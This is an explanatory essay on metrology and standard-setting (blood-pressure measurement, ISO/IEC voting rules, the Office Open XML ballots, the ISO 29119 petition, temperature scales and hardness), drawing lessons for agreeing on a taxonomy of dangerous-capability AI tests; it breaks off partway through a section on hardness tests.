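# How standards bodies reach agreement on disputed measurements, and what this means for tests of dangerous AI capabilities

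## What measurement standards are and why some quantities are disputed

Metrology, the science of measurement, covers units, the uncertainty of results, and the comparison of results between laboratories. It produces measurement standards, the shared references and procedures that let a buyer in Lagos and a seller in Lima mean the same thing by a kilogram. Most standards are uncontroversial, but standards bodies took up some quantities while experts still disagreed about what the quantity was, how to measure it, or what value should count as acceptable. Tests of whether an AI model could help cause severe harm are now in that position, and the earlier disputes offer some evidence about how experts might come to agree on them.

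### The parts of a measurement

Blood pressure makes a good example, since it is familiar and a lot can go wrong in measuring it.

The measurand is the quantity that someone sets out to determine, specified closely enough that two laboratories would measure the same thing. "Blood pressure" alone is too vague. The International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML), an intergovernmental body that harmonises the rules for measuring instruments, is more specific in *Non-invasive non-automated sphygmomanometers* (2020). It defines systolic pressure, the upper number in a reading, as the maximum pressure in the arteries when the heart contracts, and specifies that the cuff should be at heart level. Because blood has weight, each centimetre that the cuff is below the heart adds roughly 0.8 millimetres of mercury (mmHg) to the reading.

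Clinics often ignore this. In a trial reported by Johns Hopkins Medicine (2024), researchers measured the blood pressure of 133 adults in three arm positions, in random order. Compared with an arm resting on a desk, an arm in the lap raised the systolic reading by 3.9 mmHg and an arm hanging at the side raised it by 6.5. The second error would turn a reading of 133 into about 140, which American doctors class as stage 2 hypertension. An Australian analysis, *Attention to blood pressure cuff sizes is important for home and in-clinic blood pressure measurement*, cites a trial in which a cuff one size too small raised the reading by 4.8 mmHg and a cuff one size too large lowered it by 3.6. A usable definition of the measurand therefore has to specify the posture, the arm support and the cuff.

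The unit is the agreed amount in which people express the result. OIML allows two here, the kilopascal and the millimetre of mercury. A fixed factor converts one into the other, so the choice causes little trouble.

Measurement uncertainty is the range within which the measurer believes the true value to lie, at a stated level of confidence. The official vocabulary of metrology has a term for such a range, which the International Accreditation Service quotes in its glossary for calibration laboratories (IAS (2022)): a "coverage interval" contains the true values of the measurand with a stated probability. Uncertainty also affects decisions. The Portuguese Institute for Quality's *Blood Pressure Measuring Instruments* (2018) gives hospitals a rule for accepting a pressure gauge after calibration:

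|E| + |U| ≤ M

Here E is the gauge's error, U is the uncertainty of the calibration and M is the largest error the hospital will tolerate. OIML sets that limit at 3 mmHg. A gauge that reads 2 mmHg high passes if the calibrating laboratory's uncertainty is 0.5 mmHg but fails if it is 1.5 mmHg. The limit covers only the gauge, and letting the patient's arm hang adds an error more than twice as large as the limit.

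Traceability is an unbroken chain of calibrations from the instrument in use back to a recognised reference. For example, a clinic checks its gauge against a calibration laboratory's manometer, which the laboratory checks against the national pressure standard. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes in *Measurements and Standards* that the small radiation dose in a mammogram traces back to a NIST laboratory.

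Repeatability is how closely results agree when the same person measures the same thing again with the same instrument within a short time. The Johns Hopkins team took its blood pressure readings in threes, 30 seconds apart, because a single reading is unreliable. Reproducibility is how closely results agree when the person, the instrument or the place changes, and it is usually worse. In the traditional method, a nurse listens through a stethoscope as the cuff deflates and notes the pressures at which the sounds begin and end. The Portuguese Institute for Quality lists the nurse's hearing as a main limitation. Automatic monitors avoid that problem, but they calculate the result with algorithms that vary by manufacturer.

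Validity is the degree to which a test measures what its users take it to measure. A reading can be traceable and repeatable without being valid. Some patients' blood pressure rises in the presence of a doctor, the "white-coat" effect, so even a careful clinic reading misrepresents their pressure during the rest of the week. Kanbay, Copur and colleagues (2026), in a commentary on the 2025 American guideline for high blood pressure, cite studies in which such patients had no more cardiovascular disease than people with normal pressure. Readings taken at home or over a whole day predict illness and death better than clinic readings do. The clinic gauge may be accurate in these cases, but doctors want to know a patient's usual blood pressure, and a clinic reading is only a proxy for it.

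### Physical references and documentary standards

The word "standard" has two meanings that are easily confused. The first is a physical reference, something to compare an instrument against. NIST sells reference materials, such as food samples of known composition, so that laboratories can check their equipment, and nicknames them "truth in a bottle". According to the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM), its member states decided in 2018 to define all the units of the International System by constants of nature, so the basic units no longer rely on an object as their reference.

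A documentary standard is a published, agreed way of naming, doing or testing something. The kinds listed in NIST's *Documentary standards* include definitions of terms, classifications of components, test methods and sampling procedures. A taxonomy of AI tests would also be a documentary standard. Nobody has a reference sample of a dangerous capability that a laboratory could use to calibrate its tests, so agreement has to rest on documents much more than it does for pressure or mass.

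### Who sets standards, and with what authority

The Metre Convention, a treaty that representatives of 17 nations signed in Paris on 20 May 1875, created the oldest of the international bodies, the BIPM. The treaty at first covered only mass and length, and according to an encyclopedia entry, *Metre Convention*, its members extended it to all physical measurements in 1921. The BIPM has a permanent staff of about 70, and its *Associates* page counts 69 member states and 34 associates. Their delegates meet every four to six years in the General Conference on Weights and Measures, where each member state has one vote. BIPM's *28th meeting of the CGPM* (2026) records that the latest conference took place in Versailles in October 2026 and that its resolutions included one on a reference time scale for the Moon. The conference makes the final decision on how units are defined, but it does not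 decide whether a particular clinic's gauge is good enough.

OIML publishes model regulations for measuring instruments. Its member states "shall implement these Recommendations to the greatest possible extent", but national law governs enforcement.

National metrology institutes keep each country's reference standards and pass their accuracy on to industry and other laboratories. They include Britain's National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Germany's Physikalisch-Technische Bundesanstalt and, in the United States, NIST, which was founded in 1901. NIST is part of the Department of Commerce and has no regulatory power. A 1995 law gave it the task of coordinating the government's standards work with the private sector's, but the *U.S. Standards System* guide points out that the law gave it no control over what other agencies do. Some of its publications bind federal agencies by statute. According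 to IEEE's *Nist Standards*, most of the others spread because states and companies choose to adopt them, partly out of respect for NIST's technical authority. Metrology institutes have also begun to look at AI. In *The role of national metrology institutes in artificial intelligence and machine learning*, NPL argues that they can supply independent testing and methods for stating uncertainty, but concedes that scientific thoroughness makes it hard to move fast and that routine certification of AI systems is probably a job for other organizations.

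Most documentary standards come from other bodies, such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Their members are national standards bodies, which send experts to technical committees, each with its own field. The committees work towards consensus and settle the text by ballot. The resulting standards are voluntary, but they can gain legal force when a government cites them in a regulation, so the draft of ISO/IEC's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)* (2026) includes a notice asking reviewers to judge drafts with that possibility in mind.

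Companies also write standards through private consortia. The USB Implementers Forum, for example, publishes the specifications for the USB connector and licenses the logo to products that pass its tests. A consortium's authority comes from contracts and market share. It can move faster than a treaty body, and it answers mainly to its members.

### Four levels of agreement

People who say they "agree on a standard" may have agreed on any of four things, and agreeing on one does not mean they agree on the next.

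| Level | Question it settles | Blood pressure today |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | What do we call things? | Common terms for the two numbers, conflicting names for the ranges |
| Definition of the quantity | What exactly are we measuring? | Agreed |
| Test method | How do we measure it, and how do we check the device? | One common standard for checking cuff devices since 2018 |
| Acceptance threshold | Which value triggers a label or an action? | Disputed between the United States and Europe |

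A patient with a blood pressure of 134/84 has hypertension according to American cardiologists, who diagnose it from 130/80 upwards, but not according to the two main European societies, which start at 140/90. The European Society of Cardiology calls this reading "elevated", and the European Society of Hypertension calls it "high normal". At a systolic pressure of 125, the Americans and the European Society of Cardiology say "elevated", while the European Society of Hypertension says "normal". Kanbay and colleagues complain that this leaves doctors unsure which patients a clinical trial's results apply to. An international group of kidney specialists avoids the word "hypertension" when it discusses treatment.

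The guidelines differ less in practice than in their labels. The same commentary finds that they mostly agree on which patients should receive drugs and on a target below 130/80. They differ on how to treat people at lower risk and on whether to aim for a systolic pressure under 120. A review, *The "Lower Is Better" Debate in Hypertension Management*, separates the threshold for diagnosis from the decision to start treatment and from the target pressure. So a dispute over "the threshold" can be several disputes, and parties can agree on what to do about a measurement while still disagreeing about what to call it.

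### Where disputes come from

Some disputes start because there is no settled theory of what the quantity is. The extreme case is a procedure-defined quantity, which has no definition apart from the procedure that measures it. Examples are the Rockwell hardness of steel and a model's score on an AI benchmark. Blood pressure readings from automatic monitors are partly defined by procedure. The monitors track tiny pressure oscillations in the cuff, which fade gradually, with no clear break at the lower (diastolic) pressure, so each manufacturer needs an algorithm to locate that point. Diastolic pressure also has an independent definition, so outsiders can still check how well the algorithm locates it. For a purely procedure-defined quantity, they can check only whether the tester followed the procedure.

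Metrologists also disagree about their own basic terms. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), through which eight international organisations maintain the official vocabulary, has been preparing a fourth edition. The minutes of JCGM's *28th Meeting* (2026) record that its two working groups agreed on ten entries related to uncertainty but could not agree on "measurement uncertainty" itself. The existing definition is mathematical, and the proposed replacement was "doubt about the value of the measurand that remains after making a measurement". About 450 people gave an opinion at a webinar in July 2025. Two-thirds favoured the change, but half also said they needed more justification for it. The vocabulary group kept the old definition, and in January 2026 the committee sent the draft out for a six-month vote. The metrologists could leave the question open because laboratories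 already had working methods for calculating uncertainty.

Other disputes arise when organizations have a stake in rival methods. The American Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI) wrote a protocol for validating blood pressure monitors in 1987. British, German and European bodies and ISO followed with protocols that differed in sample size, choice of participants and procedure, according to the Lancet Commission on Hypertension Group's position statement on accuracy standards for these devices. *Beyond the Cuff*, a review of newer cuffless monitors, reports that AAMI required at least 85 participants, a mean error under 5 mmHg and a standard deviation under 8, while the British Hypertension Society graded devices from A to D by the share of readings within 5, 10 and 15 mmHg of the reference. If errors follow a bell curve, a device at the edge of the AAMI limits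 would have only about 39% of its readings within 5 mmHg, which puts it on the border between the two lowest British grades. A manufacturer could therefore get a better result by choosing its protocol. Each body also had publications, expertise and already-approved devices tied to its own version. AAMI, ISO and the European Society of Hypertension agreed on a single replacement only in 2018. *Home blood pressure monitoring* (2021), from the European society's working group, still found that most devices on sale had never been independently validated under any protocol.

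Even a well-understood quantity can also become contentious when the results could harm someone. The Australian cuff analysis cites an estimate that a measurement error of 5 mmHg could misclassify 84 million people worldwide, leading some to take drugs they do not need and others to miss treatment. Lowering the diagnostic threshold for high blood pressure from 140 to 130 mmHg means more people are diagnosed, though their health has not changed. Insurers, doctors and drug companies all have a stake in where the threshold is set. Better measurement cannot settle that dispute, because it is about how to weigh one harm against another.

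### Dangerous-capability tests and a taxonomy of them

A dangerous-capability test is a test of whether an AI model could do, or help people do, something that causes severe harm, such as a major cyberattack or the making of a biological weapon. A tester might have the model attack a simulated company network, or compare how well novices carry out a laboratory task with and without its help. A taxonomy of such tests would be a documentary standard that sorts them and fixes their names. For each type of test, it would record the harm, the capability tested, whether the model acts alone or assists a person, the form of the test, the tools and effort used to get the model's best performance, and the conclusions a result can support. Developers want a taxonomy so that they can test a model once and have several governments understand the result. Governments want to compare models from different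 companies and write rules that refer to existing tests instead of inventing new ones. Independent testers need shared terms to check a developer's claim, or even to confirm that they ran the same kind of test as the developer. In November 2025, the JCGM's uncertainty group held a workshop on AI, and one of its main conclusions was that metrology and AI need a shared terminology.

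## How committees reach agreement: rules, votes and interests

To share a taxonomy of tests, rival organizations must accept the same document, though many already have their own terms and tests. Standards committees have dealt with this problem for more than a century. Their rules for deciding when a group has agreed matter because a proposal can pass under one rule and fail under another, even if members' opinions are the same.

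### Why rivals agree at all

Two hypothetical makers of blood pressure monitors, A and B, have each built a laboratory around their own validation protocol, and each would like the other to adopt it. But hospitals buy more monitors from both firms when they can compare the results, so each firm would rather use the other's protocol than have two in use. The table gives illustrative gains, with A's first.

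| | B uses A's protocol | B uses B's protocol |
|---|---|---|
| A uses A's protocol | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |
| A uses B's protocol | 0, 0 | 2, 4 |

Either common protocol is stable once the firms reach it. If A is sure that B will not give in, A gets 2 by giving in and only 1 by holding out. But each firm hopes the other will give in first.

Suppose the firms cannot talk, and A sticks to its own protocol with probability p. B can expect 2p from adopting A's protocol and p + 4(1 − p) from keeping its own. These are equal when p = 0.8, and the same calculation applies to A. If both firms stick to their own protocols with this probability, they end up with a common protocol only 32% of the time, and each gains 1.6 on average. A firm whose protocol loses in committee still gets 2, so even the loser does better by letting a committee choose.

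This depends on the cost of switching. If rebuilding its laboratory costs B 1.5, then A's protocol is worth only 0.5 to B, less than B gets by keeping its own protocol, and no committee can force B to follow a voluntary standard. The table also leaves out the patients, who care more about which protocol catches bad monitors than about which firm wins.

### From proposal to publication

The *Directives, Part 1* (ISO/IEC, 2026) set out the procedure that ISO and IEC follow, and the current edition has applied since 5 October 2026. In each committee, a national standards body can be a participating member (P-member), which has to vote and contribute, or an observer (O-member), which may attend meetings and comment. Every national body may vote on the late drafts, whether or not it belongs to the committee.

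| Stage | What happens | Who decides | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Someone proposes a new standard | P-members, by two-thirds | 12-week ballot, sometimes 8 |
| Preparatory | Experts write a working draft | Working group, by consensus | No set length |
| Committee | National bodies comment on the draft | Chair, who judges consensus | 8 to 16 weeks per draft |
| Enquiry | National bodies vote and comment | All national bodies | 12 weeks |
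| Approval | National bodies vote on the final text | All national bodies | 6 weeks |
| Publication | ISO and IEC correct errors and publish | Their central offices | Up to 6 weeks |

A company cannot propose a standard directly. It has to persuade a national body, a committee or its secretariat, ISO or IEC's management, or an outside organization with the closest form of liaison status to propose it. The proposal then needs two-thirds support among the P-members, and at least four of those in favour must supply experts, or five in committees with 17 or more P-members. This rules out ideas that many countries like but few will work on. National bodies appoint the experts who then write the draft, but the experts act in a personal capacity.

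Members are supposed to settle their technical disagreements at the committee stage. The secretariat compiles the comments, and the committee must respond to each one but need not accept it. If two P-members object to the secretariat's plan for moving the draft forward, the committee must discuss it at a meeting. Drafts circulate until the chair finds consensus, which ISO/IEC define as "general agreement, characterized by the absence of sustained opposition to substantial issues". Consensus does not require unanimity, since opposition only counts if it comes from an "important part of the concerned interests", but the committee must have tried to take all views into account and reconcile them.

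This gives the committee's leadership a lot of discretion. It decides case by case who the "concerned interests" are and whether an objection amounts to sustained opposition. The leadership must try in good faith to resolve any sustained opposition. Objectors can appeal but have no veto. When the chair is unsure whether a revised draft has consensus, a two-thirds vote of the P-members can settle this.

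At the enquiry and approval stages, counting replaces judgement. A draft passes if it meets both of these conditions:

P-members in favour ÷ (P-members in favour + P-members against) ≥ 2/3

all votes against ÷ (all votes in favour + all votes against) ≤ 1/4

Both fractions exclude abstentions and any negative votes submitted without technical comments. A country that dislikes a draft for commercial reasons therefore has to find a technical objection for its vote against to count. No one may vote "yes" on the condition that the draft is changed later.

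If the enquiry draft passes and needs no technical changes, it skips the approval vote. Otherwise a project has 36 months to reach that vote, with one possible extension of up to a year, and ISO and IEC automatically cancel projects that run over. The committee and enquiry periods take at least 20 weeks of this, so most of the time is left for drafting and arguing. Time that laboratories spend comparing results with each other doesn't count toward the limit, which helps committees that are standardizing a measurement. A committee that still cannot agree may publish a Technical Specification, which needs only a two-thirds vote of the P-members. Several competing specifications may cover the same subject, so a committee can publish two disputed methods without choosing between them.

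### The Office Open XML ballots

Office Open XML is the file format Microsoft developed for its word-processing documents, spreadsheets and presentations. Microsoft took it to Ecma International, an industry association, which published it as a standard. In December 2006 Ecma submitted it to JTC 1, the joint ISO and IEC committee for information technology, which now also includes their AI committee. The submission used a "fast track" that skipped the drafting stages and gave national bodies one month to review the text and five months to vote.

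ISO had already approved a rival to Microsoft's format, the OpenDocument Format, in May 2006. Google (2007) pointed out that the vote was 23–0 among P-members and 31–0 overall. Google was not neutral, since it had argued against Microsoft's format in many countries.

Office Open XML failed both tests in the ballot that closed on 2 September 2007, according to ISO's announcement, preserved in Cover Pages' *Vote Closes on Draft ISO/IEC DIS 29500 Standard* (2007). It passed both seven months later (ISO, 2008).

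| | September 2007 | March 2008 | Required |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-members for / against / abstaining | 17 / 15 / 9 | 24 / 8 / 9 | – |
| P-member votes in favour | 53% | 75% | at least 66.7% |
| All votes against | 26% | 14% | at most 25% |

The draft narrowly failed the second test in 2007. Of the 87 countries that responded, 51 voted for, 18 voted against and 18 abstained, so 18 of the 69 votes that counted were negative. If one opponent had abstained, the figure would have been 17 of 68, exactly a quarter, and the draft would have passed that test. It would also have passed the first test if seven of the 15 P-members who voted against had abstained, or if five of them had voted in favour. Lobbyists could therefore help the draft by persuading opponents to abstain, without convincing them that the format was good.

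The dispute over late arrivals concerned the first test. The lawyer Andrew Updegrove, who followed the ballot on a standards blog, counted 11 countries that had upgraded from observer to P-member late in the process. Nine of them voted in favour, one voted against and one abstained (*Microsoft Fails to Gain Approval for OOXML*, 2007). Without them, the P-members would have split 8 to 14, or 36% in favour. The upgrades made no difference to the second test, where observers' votes count anyway. Updegrove suspected that Microsoft had encouraged the upgrades but acknowledged that this was an inference from the results.

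Microsoft's press release, which Updegrove reprinted, put support at 74%. That matches the 51 votes in favour out of 69 but leaves out the separate test for P-members, which the format failed by a wide margin.

National bodies had sent 3,500 comments with their votes. After removing duplicates, the organizers still had just over 1,000 issues for a five-day meeting in Geneva in February 2008. Delegates discussed the issues that national bodies had marked as priorities and voted on the rest. Countries then had 30 days to change their votes, and enough did for Office Open XML to be approved. BetaNews' *ISO certifies MS Office Open XML, just barely, with 75% approval* lists Canada, China, India and South Africa among the eight P-members still against. Norway's own technical committee protested against its country's vote and asked ISO to annul it, though that would have lowered the P-member result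 only from 75% to 74%.

Brazil, India, South Africa and Venezuela appealed. According to *OOXML Reaffirmed, ISO/IEC Reject Appeals* (Mackie, 2008), they complained in part that members might not have had enough time to see the final revisions before voting. The boards of ISO and IEC rejected all four appeals that August without explaining why in detail.

The second ballot met the voting rule, but it's much less clear that it produced agreement. The process left two international standards for the same kinds of document, backed by rival companies. In terms of the payoff table, each side kept its own method and ISO approved both.

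ISO and IEC have since closed part of this route. ISO (2026) announced in a circular that a new "adoption process" would replace the fast track from October 2026. P-members now vote first on whether to consider an outside document, and its sponsor must confirm that it does not conflict with an existing international standard. If the document fails the main ballot, countries cannot rescue it by changing their votes. It can continue only through the normal stages, and only if the sponsor chose that option at the start. However, a national body may still change its status in a committee at any time. ISO and IEC can demote P-members that miss ballots or stay inactive, but this does not stop countries from joining just before a vote.

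### Rough consensus, treaties and consortia

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's basic protocols, has no membership votes that anyone could swing by recruiting extra members. People take part as individuals, mostly on open mailing lists, and the chairs of a working group decide whether it has reached "rough consensus". At meetings, the chairs sometimes ask people to hum for or against an idea, to gauge support without a count. A chair is supposed to ask whether the group has properly answered an objection, regardless of how many people hold it. One engineer who has found a real flaw can therefore hold up a draft, but dislike alone should not, even if a hundred people share it. This places a lot of trust in the chairs. Agreement is also easier because engineers can write two versions of a protocol and see whether they work together, which is a quicker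 check than any available to people arguing about whether a test captures a dangerous capability.

Under the Metre Convention, by contrast, governments' delegates decide at infrequent conferences. Scientific committees prepare the resolutions, so the vote mostly confirms work that specialists have already done. This procedure suits the definition of a unit, which should rarely change, but it would be a poor fit for a list of AI tests, which testers would need to revise often.

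Consortia reach agreement faster than broader standards bodies because they have fewer members, with more similar aims. Abdu and Jacobs (2026), in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, trace their rise to around the 1980s, when small groups of private firms began to bypass the slower bodies that include many kinds of stakeholder. But those left out may refuse to adopt a consortium's standard or may start a rival consortium, and Abdu and Jacobs point out that voluntary standards lose much of their effect when too many of them compete. Competitors who settle terms among themselves also run an antitrust risk.

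### Who wins in committee

In *The New Global Rulers* (2011), the political scientists Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli treat international standard-setting as a contest, even when participants discuss only technical matters. They argue that countries have an advantage when their domestic institutions fit the international body. In ISO and IEC, each country is represented by one national body. European countries tend to have a single, well-organized body that learns of proposals early and can put forward an agreed position. American standard-setting is split among many competing organizations, so American firms often learn of proposals late or arrive without a common view. For financial reporting rules, they find that the advantage is reversed because the United States had the more unified system.

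If they are right, technical merit and market power only partly explain who gets their way, and knowing early that a committee has started work is a big advantage. Companies also have other ways to influence the outcome. Abdu and Jacobs cite research on large firms that push for complicated standards to keep smaller competitors out, or influence a committee through its membership and the research they fund.

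JoAnne Yates and Craig Murphy give a more favourable account in *Engineering Rules* (2019), a history of standard-setting since 1880. They describe a movement of engineers who saw committee work as a public service and built procedures that made producers argue with users and independent experts. In their view, these voluntary committees supplied common standards that markets and governments often failed to provide. The two books can be reconciled, because a common standard can benefit nearly everyone even when the one chosen benefits some much more than others, as in the payoff table. How well the public does depends largely on whether anyone on the committee represents it.

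A company's own AI benchmark has not gone through this process. Abdu and Jacobs argue that AI developers borrow the authority of standards by describing their in-house evaluations in the language of standards, although no outside parties have had to agree to them. They observe that evaluators in other fields check products against standards that people have already negotiated, whereas in AI the evaluations came before such standards.

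### The petition against a software testing standard

In 2014 a group of software testers tried to stop a standard that an ISO committee had already agreed on. The standard, ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119, covers the concepts, processes, documents and techniques of software testing. It came from a working group under the subcommittee that also writes ISO's software quality models, and it drew heavily on older British standards, according to the testing group of BCS, the British professional society for computing. The working group presented it as "an internationally agreed set of standards" that any organization could use with any software development method.

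Three parts of ISO 29119, a software testing standard, were already out when the International Society for Software Testing launched its "Stop 29119" petition. InfoQ (2014), a trade publication, described the reaction among testers as largely negative. Many thought the standard too prescriptive and objected that it left out "context-driven" testing, in which the right way to test depends on the project. Some also resented the price, which Bloor's *A storm about testing* (2014) put at about £120. One signatory, writing in TechWell's *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love ISO 29119* (2014), expected that a costly and complicated standard would not improve testing but would create an industry of trainers and compliance consultants, as other rules had.

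The standard was voluntary, but in a Q&A published by the testing consultancy DevelopSense, the petitioners worried that a lawyer or auditor might one day ask a tester why they had not followed the internationally agreed method. They wanted a public record of opposition to point to.

They also disputed the word "agreed". James Christie, commenting on the testing blog Satisfice (2014), quoted ISO's definition of consensus and accused the working group of meeting it by treating its opponents as irrelevant. This objection would probably fail under the current Directives, because an outside petition does not count as sustained opposition unless someone also expressed that opposition at a minuted meeting of the committee or one of its groups.

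Stuart Reid, who led the working group, rejected the charge that big business ran it. In a passage quoted by DevelopSense, he wrote that seven editors did most of the work, and that six came from a government department, a charity, a university and three testing consultancies, two of them small, while the seventh was semi-retired. Andrew Banks, a member of the British panel that followed the work, replied in *ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119 Faces Objections* that the critics would achieve more through their national standards bodies, which were open to them.

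Reid's list answers the claim about big business, though three of the seven editors worked for firms that sell testing services. Banks was right about the procedure, but people who think no such standard should exist would have to spend years helping to write it, with no veto at the end. The petition doesn't show how many testers agreed with it, and those who had no objection had little reason to write about the standard.

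The dispute was about whether testing should have standards at all, as well as who sat on the committee. In another post on DevelopSense, an opponent accepted standards for communication protocols and for physical things that have to fit together, but not for testing, where he or she thought the work needs to vary. In effect, this denies that the payoff table applies to testing. Two phones need the same protocol to exchange a message, but a tester gains little when a tester at another company works the same way. The argument is weaker when outsiders have to compare the results, as governments want to do with tests of dangerous AI capabilities. Even then, it supports standardizing what testers report before standardizing how they look for problems.

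The petition did not stop the standard. IEEE (2022) lists a revised first part as active. In July 2025, ANSI (2025), the American member of ISO, listed a fifteenth part, on checking code without running it, among new projects.

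## Adopting a working scale before the theory is settled: temperature and hardness

A committee vote can get everyone to use the same method without showing that the method gives correct values. Physicists had this problem with temperature in the eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries, when they had good thermometers but no settled theory of heat. They chose a scale anyway and corrected it later. Metallurgists had a similar problem with hardness and ended up with several scales, which they still use side by side.

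### The circularity problem

Someone reading a mercury thermometer sees the length of a column and infers the temperature from it. Other liquids expand differently. Suppose a maker fills three thermometers with mercury, alcohol and water, marks each at 0 °C in freezing water and at 100 °C in boiling water, and divides the space between into equal degrees. When the mercury thermometer reads 50, the alcohol one reads 44 and the water one reads 26.

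Hasok Chang, a historian and philosopher of science, calls the difficulty of choosing between them the "problem of nomic measurement" ("nomic" means "involving a law"). In NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of course slides on Chang's 2004 book of that name, the problem has four steps:

1. Someone wants to measure a quantity X, such as temperature.
2. Nobody can observe X directly, so they infer it from something they can observe, Y, such as the length of a column of mercury.
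3. The inference needs a law, X = f(Y).
4. To test the law they would need values of both X and Y, but they have no values of X until they have the law.

Jean-André De Luc, a Genevan natural philosopher, tried to get around this in 1772 by mixing water. Equal amounts of freezing and boiling water should give a mixture halfway between the two, or 40 on his 80-degree scale. A mercury thermometer read 38.6 at that point, an alcohol one 33.7 and a water one 19.2, so De Luc preferred mercury. But this method works only if water needs the same amount of heat for every degree. John Dalton and René-Just Haüy worked from different versions of the theory that heat is a fluid. Dalton concluded that the mixtures were hotter than De Luc had calculated, and Haüy concluded that they were colder. Neither side could check the assumption about water without a thermometer that the other side trusted.

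### Regnault's comparability test

In 1847 the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault published results from a test of thermometers that needed no theory of heat. If a type of thermometer gives true temperatures, all thermometers of that type must at least agree with each other. Regnault compared thermometers of the same type and rejected the type if they disagreed, which he could do without knowing which one was right.

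A mercury thermometer's reading depends on the expansion of its glass as well as its mercury. Regnault found that instruments made from different kinds of glass agreed at 100 °C but diverged above it. In an air thermometer, the user infers the temperature from the pressure of air in a bulb. Regnault filled two of these with different amounts of air, so that their pressures at 0 °C were 763 and 583 millimetres of mercury, and their readings stayed close together.

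| What Regnault compared | Disagreement near 200 °C | Disagreement at the highest temperature compared |
|---|---|---|
| Mercury in crystal and in ordinary glass | 1.55 °C | 6.50 °C (at 350 °C) |
| Air at two densities | 0.02 °C | 0.29 °C (at 340 °C) |
| Air and an acidic sulphur gas | 1.21 °C | 2.95 °C (at 321 °C) |

Regnault decided to use only the air thermometer above 100 °C, but his apparatus still used mercury thermometers to measure the temperature of the air in the thin tubes leading from the bulb. Chang argues that this was acceptable because the tubes held so little air that an error there hardly mattered, and because the test applied to the final readings, however Regnault had obtained them.

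The test assumes that a real physical property has only one value in a given situation, which no experiment can prove. The test also might not have settled which type of thermometer to use. Two types could each have been consistent and still have disagreed with each other, as the sulphur gas shows is possible for gases, or every type could have failed. Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* points out that Regnault showed only that air thermometers were more consistent than their rivals. If the pressure of air rose unevenly with the true temperature, all air thermometers could be wrong by the same amount and still pass.

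### From Kelvin's definition to ITS-90

In the mid-nineteenth century William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, found a definition of temperature that did not depend on any particular substance. It came from the theory of heat engines, which turn part of the heat flowing from a hot body to a cold one into work. The efficiency of an ideal engine depends only on the two temperatures, whatever the engine is made of. In the modern form of the definition:

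efficiency = 1 − T(cold) / T(hot)

The efficiency therefore fixes the ratio of the two temperatures, and once physicists assign a number to one reproducible state, all other temperatures follow. This scale is called thermodynamic temperature. Nobody can build an ideal engine, but the theory also implies that the pressure of an ideal gas at constant volume is proportional to thermodynamic temperature, so a gas thermometer can measure it if the user corrects for how real gases differ from ideal ones. Regnault had chosen his air thermometers before there was a theory of what they measured, and Thomson and James Joule later found that they agreed in practice with the new scale, according to *On a Practical Constant-Volume Air Thermometer*.

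Accurate gas thermometry is slow and difficult, so the bodies of the Metre Convention built practical scales to use alongside the theoretical one. In 1927 the General Conference on Weights and Measures provisionally adopted an International Temperature Scale to replace differing national scales. *Guide to the Realization of the ITS-90* (Fellmuth, 2018) describes how the 1927 scale worked. The conference assigned numbers to reproducible events such as the melting of silver, chose three kinds of instrument to cover different ranges, and specified formulas for the temperatures in between. One instrument took over from another at 660 °C. Aluminium's freezing point was slightly too high for the lower-range instrument and slightly too low for the upper-range one, so aluminium officially had no freezing temperature on the scale.

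Everyone involved knew that the scale only approximated thermodynamic temperature. The text of the 1960 revision, *International Practical Temperature Scale of 1948*, acknowledges the differences but recommends keeping the assigned values until experimenters had measured them better. In 1976 the thermometry committee issued a provisional scale for temperatures between 0.5 and 30 kelvins. The committee approved several ways of realizing it so that laboratories would adopt it quickly, although these could give slightly different results. It judged that having a working scale until the next full revision was worth some inconsistency.

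The current scale is the International Temperature Scale of 1990, or ITS-90. Mangum (1990), in *Special Report on the International Temperature Scale of 1990*, reports that the committee completed it at a three-day meeting in September 1989, and it came into force the following January. Over most of its range the instrument is a platinum thermometer, whose electrical resistance R rises with temperature. The user works with the ratio

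W = R(at the unknown temperature) / R(at 0.01 °C)

where 0.01 °C is the triple point of water, at which ice, liquid water and vapour coexist. ITS-90 supplies a standard curve, Wr, for how this ratio changes with temperature in a reference thermometer. Real thermometers deviate slightly from the curve. Between 0 and 30 °C the scale treats the deviation as

W − Wr = a(W − 1)

The user finds the constant a by measuring W at the melting point of gallium, which the scale sets at 29.7646 °C. Two thermometers that meet the requirements can differ by half a thousandth of a degree or more at temperatures between the fixed points, and both readings count as correct.

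The numbers assigned to the fixed points do not change while the scale is in force, even if researchers find that they are biased, according to BIPM's *Mise en pratique for the definition of the kelvin in the SI* (2019). BIPM publishes the corrections in a separate table, *Updated Estimates of the Differences between Thermodynamic Temperature T and the ITS-90*. On ITS-90 water boils at 99.974 °C, and the best estimate of the thermodynamic value is 0.0097 °C higher. At the freezing point of copper, about 1,085 °C, the difference is 0.052 °C, with a standard uncertainty of 0.020 °C. Most users will never notice either difference, and those who would can look up the correction. In terms of the four levels of agreement, Kelvin's work supplied the definition of the quantity, ITS-90 is an agreed test method, and BIPM publishes an estimate of the gap between them.

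The practical scale, ITS-90, may eventually become unnecessary. Since 2019 the kelvin has been defined by a fixed value of the Boltzmann constant, which links temperature to energy, and BIPM expects direct measurements of thermodynamic temperature to replace the scale gradually. In *Dissemination of thermodynamic temperature by gas thermometry below 300 K*, Gavioso, Steur and colleagues (2026) argue that direct methods are already about as accurate as the scale below about 27 °C. They describe an international blind comparison of these methods, due to finish in 2026.

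### Hardness: several scales and no common quantity

Hardness is, loosely, a material's resistance to denting. Manufacturers measure it because the tests are quick and cheap and give some indication of strength and resistance to wear. The three best-known tests all press a hard object into the metal, but they differ in the object's shape, the force applied and what the tester measures afterwards.

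| Test | Object pressed in | What the tester measures | Hardness number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brinell | Ball, often 10 mm across | Width of the dent | Force ÷ curved area of the dent |
| Vickers | Diamond pyramid | Diagonals of the dent | Force ÷ area of the dent's sloping sides |
| Rockwell C | Diamond cone | Depth of the dent | 100 − (depth ÷ 0.002 mm) |

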